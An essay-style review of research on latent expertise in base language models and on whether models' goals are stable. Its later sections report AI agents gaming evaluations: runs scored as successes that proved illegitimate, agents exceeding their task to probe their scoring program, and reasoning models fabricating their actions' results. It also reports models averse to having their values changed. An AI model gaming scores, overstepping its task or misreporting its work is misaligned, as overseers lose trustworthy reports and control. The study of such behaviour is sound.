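*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that base models did better than both human experts and their own post-trained versions on a test called BrainBench. The test uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with different results, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases", and left the background and methods alone. Models and experts had to pick the real abstract from each pair.

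The human participants were 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, who read both versions and chose one. The researchers didn't ask the models to choose. They calculated how surprising each model found each version, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *t* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probabilities on average. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

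The 15 models, from 2022 and 2023, averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the human experts and 50% for guessing. The human figure rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question were counted.

The models might have memorised the real abstracts, so Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a model predicts a text well even though the text is hard to compress, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But the check failed to separate articles that were in some models' training data from articles that were not, so it seems to detect only text that appeared many times in training. In a better check, they trained a small model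 from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test abstracts, and it also beat the experts.

The rewritten sentences might also have sounded slightly unnatural. When the models received only those sentences, without the background and methods, they did much worse, so awkward wording cannot explain most of their success.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. This suggests that the models succeed by learning which results tend to go with which methods, and do not need to read a paper in anything like the way a person does. The follow-up used the same problems, so it does not show whether the advantage over experts would hold for new studies.

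Nobody had trained these models to predict experiments, and the base models scored about three percentage points higher than the versions adapted for chat. The ability was therefore latent in the sense of stored but not expressed. It was present in the probabilities whether or not the model could have put it into words. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised one model's score only from 83% to 86%. However, a scientist planning an experiment would want a result predicted from the methods alone, which is much harder than choosing between two results.

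### Counting a problem as solved after many attempts

For problems that require a written solution, researchers often look for latent ability by letting a model try many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test each time it tries, while a trained version always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

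| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 20 | 33% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 98% | 80% |

The trained model looks far more capable when each model gets one attempt per problem, but with 200 attempts the base model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model still fails on a fifth of them. In this example, training made the model much more reliable but did not enable it to solve anything new.

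Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

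In another experiment, the researchers followed a single model through training. Its success rate on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model more likely to produce solutions that had earned a reward, and less likely to reach a correct answer in some of the less common ways. On a difficult mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

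*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later found the same thing on school mathematics. It examined 29 problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of them on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training came from putting answers in the expected format, though longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

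The training method partly explains these results. It trains the network on its own attempts, so a solution that the network never produces cannot earn a reward. Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which one model learns from another model's written solutions. They examined a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and found that it solved more problems than the corresponding base model at every number of attempts they tried. Distillation can therefore give the smaller model a skill it lacked.

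### When many attempts prove little

A high pass@k can also come from luck. On a medical exam with four options per question, a person who knows no medicine and guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting a question right in one attempt, but a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of getting it right at least once in 20 attempts. That person could therefore pass the exam if it were scored by pass@20.

Guessing is harder without a list of options, but it can still succeed with enough attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts, a number that Yue and colleagues regard as realistic. They therefore read the solutions that led to correct answers on the hardest problems. In school mathematics, the base model solved 25 problems while being right less than 5% of the time, and 24 of these had at least one properly reasoned solution.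 On the competition problems, five out of six did. The pattern was the same in programming, which gives stronger evidence because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

So the base models could produce real solutions, but not reliably enough to count as experts in practice. A physician who gives a patient 49 wrong diagnoses and then a right one is no use if the patient cannot tell which to believe. A base model's rare successes are useful where something else can recognise them, such as a program that checks proofs, but much less useful for a diagnosis that only months of treatment would confirm.

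The answer also depends on whether we count whole solutions or the steps in them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution on about 0.08% of attempts (0.7²⁰), so 200 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the solution 82% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new. A base model can therefore have a pass@k of zero on a task and still have most of what the task requires.

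### Problems that the starting model never solved

Reinforcement learning can produce skill without any human examples, as it did in AlphaZero, so it isn't limited in principle to strengthening what a network could already do. Sun, Cao and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They cite earlier work by Mingjie Liu and others, whose prolonged training method, ProRL, improved a model on letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly. For a cleaner test, Sun and Cao's team wanted problems that no model could have encountered before.

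Researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the pattern of colours on a tape. They invented a programming notation for it and generated new problems, such as accepting only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Their starting model, a small version of Qwen3, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, but it solved all of them after the right training.

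Getting there took several stages:

1. The researchers first rewarded only programs that passed every test. The model learned nothing, because no attempt earned a reward.
2. They then gave partial credit for each test passed. The model improved, but soon stopped improving, and it still wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time.
3. From there, they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
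4. The model then suddenly began to solve the problems, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Each training step normally included 768 attempts, so if correct programs had been merely uncommon, some would have earned a reward in the first stage and training could have made them more likely. Because that stage failed, it is hard to explain the result as training strengthening complete solutions that the model already produced occasionally.

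Training may still have added less than these results suggest. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model could do. The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, so its success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, but not necessarily zero. The puzzles also resemble textbook computer science exercises with finite-state machines, which are simple rule-following devices. Some of the ideas behind the working programs were therefore probably familiar to the model, although the notation and the programs themselves were new.

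The researchers also tested how far such skills transfer, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills. They did badly when a problem required a different approach, for example when special starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path. Training had produced a narrower skill than we would expect from an expert.

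These results are compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who tested particular training methods on familiar kinds of problem and left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Sun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training methods weaker. It is more likely to produce new skills when the starting model fails completely and the reward gives credit for progress.

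### Recovering a concept without an answer key

Training usually includes correct answers, so an improvement may come from those answers or from what the base model already knew. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed this ambiguity by training base models on labels the models had generated themselves.

In one task, the model had to judge whether proposed solutions to mathematical problems were correct. The researchers gave it the solutions without saying which were right, and their method searched for a set of "true" and "false" labels with two properties. Each label had to be easy for the model to predict from all the others, and the labels could not contradict one another, as they would if two different answers to the same problem were both "true". The search maximised this score:

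score = α × Σ log P(labelᵢ | itemᵢ, all other labelled items) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The search began with about eight random labels. It then added or revised one label at a time, usually keeping a change if it raised the score. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels.

The resulting models matched models trained on the correct labels, both at judging mathematical solutions and on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions on which "Professor Smith" had done well. Yet with an ordinary prompt, the base model had often done no better than guessing. No one had supplied the right answers, so the base model must already have had some way to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

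A test that the method was expected to fail supports this interpretation. The researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, then used the method to identify the better poems. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the base model's concept of a good poem matched this preference. If the method had succeeded, something other than the base model's own concepts would have to explain its successes elsewhere.

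It also worked on a task that people find difficult. Given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, the model identified which was which 80% of the time, as accurately as when it was given correct labels. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. This shows that a model can have a latent ability that its users lack, though people don't train for years to guess an author's gender.

A concept can organise the labels neatly without being the true one. For example, if a base model represented what most physicians believe about a disease more clearly than the truth, the search might return the common belief.

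### Facts that a model half knows

Facts can be latent too. Medical databases give each symptom an arbitrary identifier. The identifier for "ataxia", a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251, and nobody can work that out from the word's meaning. A model therefore either already has some trace of the association or has to learn it.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been post-trained, on 800 such terms. The model's most probable answer was the correct identifier for only 22 of them. They then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was correct. Finally, they trained the model on all 800 term-identifier pairs, going through them 20 times.

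The model learned 98.4% of the terms it had latent knowledge of and 69.7% of the others. (These figures come from the paper's results; its discussion gives 100% and 60%.) The terms it had latent knowledge of took about 3 rounds to learn on average, compared with about 11 for the others. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and identifiers appeared in medical literature.

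Training therefore strengthened associations the model already had and apparently added several hundred new ones. Some of those several hundred may have been present before training but too weak to detect. If the model had a 1% chance of giving a particular identifier in each sample, 50 samples would include it only about 40% of the time.

In a related experiment with a database of genes, researchers withheld 379 terms that the model had got wrong and trained it on others. The model got only 22 of the withheld terms right at some point, and nearly all of these were in the small group for which it had latent knowledge. Of 43 identifiers that the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, mostly ones that were not in the training set. An improved score can therefore hide losses elsewhere in the same subject.

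A model may also be able to state a fact without being able to use it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call facts "active" if a model can build new learning on them and "inert" if it can only recall them. To test whether a model's knowledge of which continent each city is in was active, for example, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. They taught the model that the emblem of Paris was a crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would also choose the crab for Munich.

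Across eleven models and 70 kinds of fact, the better a simple probe could read the original facts off the activations before this training, the better the models generalised, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlation remained at 0.70 or higher after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how often the subjects appeared in text, and how many examples the model received. When models chose the wrong animal, their mistakes matched the probe's top predictions about the continent more often than they matched the model's own answers. A model's answers about a subject are therefore an incomplete guide to what its later learning can draw on. The study did not change the representations to see whether generalisation changed too, so it does not establish that models generalise better because the facts are easier to read.

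### Literary analysis, where base models nearly fail

The evidence is quite different when the task is to explain something in prose. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) contains 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, each with the expert's ideal answer. One question is what a speaker means by replying "Drop the lore man" to someone who has a lot of background to explain. A full answer must give both possible meanings, "tell me" and "leave it out".

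Experts marked the answers, with partial credit for incomplete ones. Two base models scored almost nothing:

| Model family | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3 14B | 2.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7% | 40.5% |

Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills piece by piece and doesn't produce a general ability to interpret language. The models' errors are consistent with the lack of a general ability. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored only 72.3%, and all 17 models got zero on a question about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot.

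The first half is less certain, because the test was badly suited to base models. They received questions without worked examples, and a base model may continue such a question with something other than an answer. They also had shorter output limits, and the Mistral base model left 22 questions blank. The experts could see which model had written each answer. Rewording the questions made little difference. The base models still scored below 8% with an AI system as the judge, but the reworded questions had the same weaknesses.

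BrainBench tested its base models without requiring an answer, and they did better than their chat versions. A study by Hu and Levy, which the LALA paper cites, found the same kind of gap in linguistics, where models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. So the base models may have had some knowledge of literature and language that the LALA questions did not bring out.

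Someone could test this by combining the two methods. An expert would write a subtly wrong version of each ideal answer, matched in length and style, and researchers would measure which version a base model rated as more probable. If the base model favored the right answers about as often as its post-trained version did, the analysis would be largely latent, and post-training would mainly have taught the model to write it down. If the base model did no better than chance, the case that post-training added a new skill would be much stronger.

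### An experiment that would separate the two

The expertise that looks most latent is recognition, such as telling which result fits a method, whether a solution is correct, or which claim is a misconception. The ability to solve fairly standard problems in mathematics and programming also looks latent, though a base model solves them too rarely to be useful. Training most clearly added associations that the model had no detectable trace of before, long solutions in an unfamiliar notation, and methods copied from a stronger model. We won't know which group literary analysis belongs to until someone tests base models more fairly.

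Most of these studies start with a finished base model and try to infer what it contained. A more decisive experiment would control what went into it. Researchers could train two small base models on the same text, except that one would receive nothing about inherited diseases. They would then give copies of each model one of two kinds of post-training. Both would teach it to answer medical questions, but only one would include inherited diseases. Finally, they would test all four models on new cases of inherited disease:

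| | Post-training on other diseases only | Post-training that includes inherited diseases |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model trained with text on inherited diseases** | A high score would mean that post-training brought out existing knowledge | A higher score than with the other post-training would mean that the additional examples helped |
| **Base model trained without that text** | The score would show how far general medical knowledge goes | A high score would mean that post-training can put the expertise in |

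The experiment would need test cases that a model can't solve by remembering an example from post-training. Researchers have already used similar omissions to study an assistant's constitution. The main obstacle is cost, since each base model needs its own first stage of training. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but post-training might bring out more expertise in a large one.

Mehri and Schütze's method offers a cheaper way to test whether an existing model has particular knowledge. Researchers could teach a base model that the emblem of Fabry disease and Gaucher disease is a crab and that of phenylketonuria is a zebra, with enough other examples to make the pattern learnable. Fabry and Gaucher disease both result from a failure to break down substances in a part of the cell called the lysosome, whereas phenylketonuria is a disorder of amino acids. If the model then chose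 the crab for Pompe disease, another lysosomal disorder, it would have used a grouping it already had, because the animals contain no information about medicine. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, since the model might be able to state what causes Pompe disease and still be unable to use that knowledge to choose the emblem.

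## Whether a model's goals hold steady

Developers use post-training to teach an assistant skills and to give it lasting aims, such as helping its users and telling the truth. How steady these aims are matters to every view of agency. Interpretationists attribute a goal to a system only if the goal explains what the system does in many situations. If the agent that repairs the shop's discounts tries to get the price right under one wording of the request but only to pass the tests under another, neither goal predicts much of its behavior. On the character view, goals should last as long as the persona does and change when it changes. People who regard language models as tools expect the apparent goals to change with the prompt.

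It would be hard to credit a system with desires if they changed every time a prompt was reworded. Steadiness alone does not make a system an agent, though, since a thermostat can hold the same setting for years.

### Fitting a scale of values to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single scale of values could account for a model's preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

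Next, they looked for the utilities that best predicted these choices. A utility is a number that expresses how much the chooser values an outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The formula for a choice between two outcomes is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

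Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. When two outcomes have the same average utility, Φ(0) gives 50%.

In an invented example, the parrot has an average utility of 0 and a variance of 0.64, and the property right has an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.36. The difference in averages is 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose the property right Φ(0.6), or about 73%, of the time. If the end of malaria has an average of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36, the model should choose it over the property right 88% of the time and over the parrot 95% of the time. A model that usually chose the property right over the parrot and the end of malaria over the property right, but the parrot over the end of malaria, would have circular preferences, which no set of utilities could fit.

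Larger models came closer to ranking outcomes on a single scale. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce them 25% of the time. Probes also predicted the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

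These results suggest that models do not answer such questions at random. They are weaker evidence that wording does not matter, because pooling the two orders hides some of its effects. A model that always answered "A" would choose every outcome half the time, so it would appear indifferent in the fitted utilities. That is reasonable for a model without a preference, but it means the utilities describe an average over both orders and may not predict the answer to either version of a question.

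### Preferences that depend on the options

*Utility Engineering* calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But the researchers had given the model no way to say that it valued the lives equally.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time, on two scales. On a four-point scale without a middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

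This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias about nationality, though it does not fully explain the earlier figure. A person who values all lives equally might still lean towards one country when forced to choose. But that leaning should only break ties. One extra life on the other side would outweigh it, so the exchange rate would be close to one to one. Khan and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates. To settle this, researchers would have to offer the neutral option when the numbers of lives differ. Post-training may also have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, in which case its neutral answers could reveal less than its forced choices.

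Other preferences also shifted with changes to the prompt. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. The researchers also had models rate cover letters rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager also significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, some of them different from the first three.

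People's answers also depend on how a survey presents the options, so sensitivity to format does not prove that models have no preferences. The formula may explain why some preferences would be more fragile than others. If two outcomes differ in utility by 0.1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better one only 54% of the time, and a slight change in wording could reverse the result. With a difference of 2, it chooses the better one 98% of the time. The two studies' results would be consistent if models had firm preferences about large differences and hardly any about small ones. Neither study tested this directly. An interpretationist would need to know which preferences survive rewording before using them to explain a model's actions.

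### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

What a model does when it has a task is better evidence of a goal than what it says it prefers. Success alone is a poor measure, because a weak chess player may try as hard to win as a grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses its own abilities to reach the goal in its prompt:

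goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (result of fully using its abilities − result of acting at random)

In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model could reach 17 cm by making full use of its abilities but reaches only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A second model that is worse at measuring might be capable of only 16 cm. If it reached 16 cm, it would score 1, although its tower would be lower than the first model's.

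To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested each ability separately. For instance, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated thousands of towers using the errors they had measured, and calculated how well the model should do at the whole task.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

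The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and in a roughly similar order on willingness to rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out a difficulty with measuring goals through behaviour. If a mouse cannot reach any cheese, wandering at random does as well as the best possible search, so some measures would count the wandering as pursuit of cheese. Under the formula of Everitt and colleagues, the mouse's score would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. A behavioural test can therefore detect a goal only where the system's choices affect whether it reaches the goal.

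A low score may also reflect a conflict between goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and note that post-training may have taught models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those aims consistently. To find out, researchers could vary how much effort each measurement requires and check whether one fixed trade-off between speed and accuracy explains how many measurements the model makes.

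### Steady errors and scattered errors

An agent with a steady but wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study mistakes. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it twice:

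| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 and 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they adapted the division so that bias meant a tendency towards a particular wrong option. For programming tasks, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

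The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones also varied more, although they were about as accurate, so the pattern isn't fully explained by hard questions taking more reasoning.

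Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became more scattered or stayed about the same. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they apparently learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

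Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as statistics predicts, but left the bias unchanged. An LLM agent usually can't benefit from this when it acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence partly supports this, since long attempts at the tasks they measured often failed in ways that no single wrong goal would explain. But a model with a steady goal can also produce scattered results. If it is unsure of an answer, it may give a different one each time while always trying to be right.

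The measure also gives only the share of a model's error that is due to variance. If a model's error fell from 10 to 2 while its variance fell from 5 to 1.6, that share would rise from 50% to 80%, even though the model had become more accurate and more consistent. The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error as models become more capable. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model that has learned, for example, to please its users at the expense of the truth.

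### Strengthening a belief inside the model

Representationalists also need evidence that internal states guide behaviour. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for such states in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues asked questions the models could normally answer, but added false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

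The researchers measured how strongly each candidate answer was present by copying activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run. That run began "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied activations replaced those for "x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point in the reasoning. They repeated this for many positions and layers and subtracted the false answer's score from the true one's, so a positive result meant the true answer was stronger.

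| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, asserted as true | −0.35 | 0.21 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the models were doing more than repeating a word they had just read. They also gave false claims more weight when the prompt attributed them to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post, which is how a believer should treat evidence. But a bare assertion was enough to make the false answer stronger than the true one inside Gemma, typically on questions it had answered correctly without the assertion.

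The researchers then changed the models' activations directly by adding an internal state that represented the answer a model had not chosen. They added it at intervals while the model reasoned and stopped before the final answer. They measured the gap between the scores the model gave to the two answers. Depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened, the gap moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. These shifts did not always change the model's answer.

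The result is evidence that these states help cause the model's answers, which a probe alone could not establish. It is less clear that they are beliefs. A representation of New York can be active because the model is considering that answer, or even because it is rejecting it. Yalon and colleagues averaged over all of the reasoning to reduce this problem, but a belief that New York is the capital of France involves more than a strong representation of New York. Researchers could test for the belief by strengthening that representation and then asking the model which city the French president works in.

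The experiment also held the model's goal fixed, because the task was always to answer a question. A model could have beliefs that guide its answers without having lasting desires. Mazeika and colleagues found information about utilities in the activations, but only with probes.

### Long tasks and whose goal they serve

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that LLM agents lack the continuity that agency requires, because the underlying model has no memory between calls, samples at random and is sensitive to wording. Stored notes help, but the agent's apparent persistence then depends on which notes its program keeps and how it summarises them.

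If these weaknesses were severe enough, LLM agents would rarely finish long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task they can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the experts' times. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself may take more or less time.

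METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. It corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the corrected figure as about 12 hours. For an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reports at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR has published no time horizon for several newer models, so these figures do not measure what the best current systems can do. The figures are also for software tasks, where an agent can usually run its work and see whether it fails.

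Success at such tasks is good evidence that something keeps the agent on course. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that never corrected its mistakes would have to get each step right 99.3% of the time to succeed half the time (0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). An agent that notices mistakes can succeed with less reliable steps, but it has to compare its results with what it is trying to achieve and choose its next step accordingly. Either way, random draws and accidents of wording cannot be throwing it off course very often. A model can succeed at longer tasks and still fail in inconsistent ways, so lengthening horizons are compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues.

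An agent can work competently for a long time without showing whose goal it is pursuing, or even exactly what the goal is. An agent that repairs a shop's software may be carrying out the owner's instruction, doing what a conscientious Assistant would do, or trying to pass the tests. As long as these aims agree, the agent takes the same steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with a different aim may appear helpful because helpful behaviour serves that aim. Success therefore becomes weaker evidence about an agent's goals as the agent becomes more capable.

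Cases where the aims would lead to different behaviour are more informative. According to Metavert, a METR report found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on review. An aim of getting a passing score explains the behaviour in those runs better than an aim of doing the work as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that a group of OpenAI agents that exceeded their assigned task in July 2026 seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the program that scored them worked.

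The most plausible explanation for the agents' interest in the scoring program is that it could help them get a better score, which is a different goal from the one their developers had in mind. Reward during training could have produced a lasting tendency to seek high scores, or the agents could have inferred from their situation that the score was what mattered. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving agents similar tasks with no score, and others in which a higher score clearly defeats the user's purpose. If agents still looked for something to score well on, the tendency would be more than a response to their instructions.

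### Results that would move each side

None of these experiments meets the enactivist standard of autonomous agency, because nothing is at stake for the model. Mazeika and colleagues come closest with their finding that larger models are more averse to futures in which their values have changed. But this was a stated preference, and the model lost nothing when that preference was not met. Enactivists would have more reason to reconsider if an agent kept following a norm after its instructions changed, and if its continued operation depended on doing so.

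Those who compare models to libraries and markets can explain the fitted utilities without assuming agency. Larger models have more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from much the same text. Shared text would explain where the preferences came from, but a model could still act on them. If a model kept pursuing an aim through long tasks, across many wordings and against its prompt, that aim would be much harder to describe as a summary of what people have written.

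Interpretationism could gain more support than other views from models' behavior on long tasks, but sensitivity to wording also threatens it more. Interpretationists could test their view by fitting a model's utilities to its answers in one format and using them to predict what it does as an LLM agent under differently worded instructions. If the utilities predicted its choices better than the instructions alone did, interpretationists would have reason to attribute desires to the model. If not, they could still attribute goals to an agent within a single session, but they should stop making claims about what the model wants in general. Representationalists would also want an experiment like that of Yalon and colleagues, in which researchers altered the representation of a goal and the agent then found suitable new ways to achieve the new goal.

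On the character view, a model's goals should hold steady while its persona does and change when the persona changes. The evidence for this is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate American politicians, and the simulated politicians' utilities separated left from right, even though the same weights produced them all. But when Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from particular countries, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. An optimised prompt reduced the ratio to about two. The models may have produced consistent characters that didn't closely resemble real people, or no consistent characters at all.

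To test whether a model's goals belong to the persona it plays or to the network itself, researchers could fit separate utilities to several personas in one model, each under many wordings of the questions. If the character view is right, utilities should differ less between wordings for the same persona than between personas. A preference that stayed the same under every persona, including ones who ought to reject it, would more likely be an aim of the network. The bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5's imagined coin flips might be an example.

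## How models and human experts compare at experts' work

We can't learn much from a claim that a model is "as good as an expert" until we know how good the experts are. In some professions, experienced people make judgements that outsiders cannot match, but in others they do no better than a simple formula, so a model could equal them without having much expertise.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

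In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when expert intuition can be trusted. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would go and act on it, often with great success. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition misled people, including trained statisticians. To their surprise, they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer cues to what will happen and a chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback.

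Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early 20th-century physician accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

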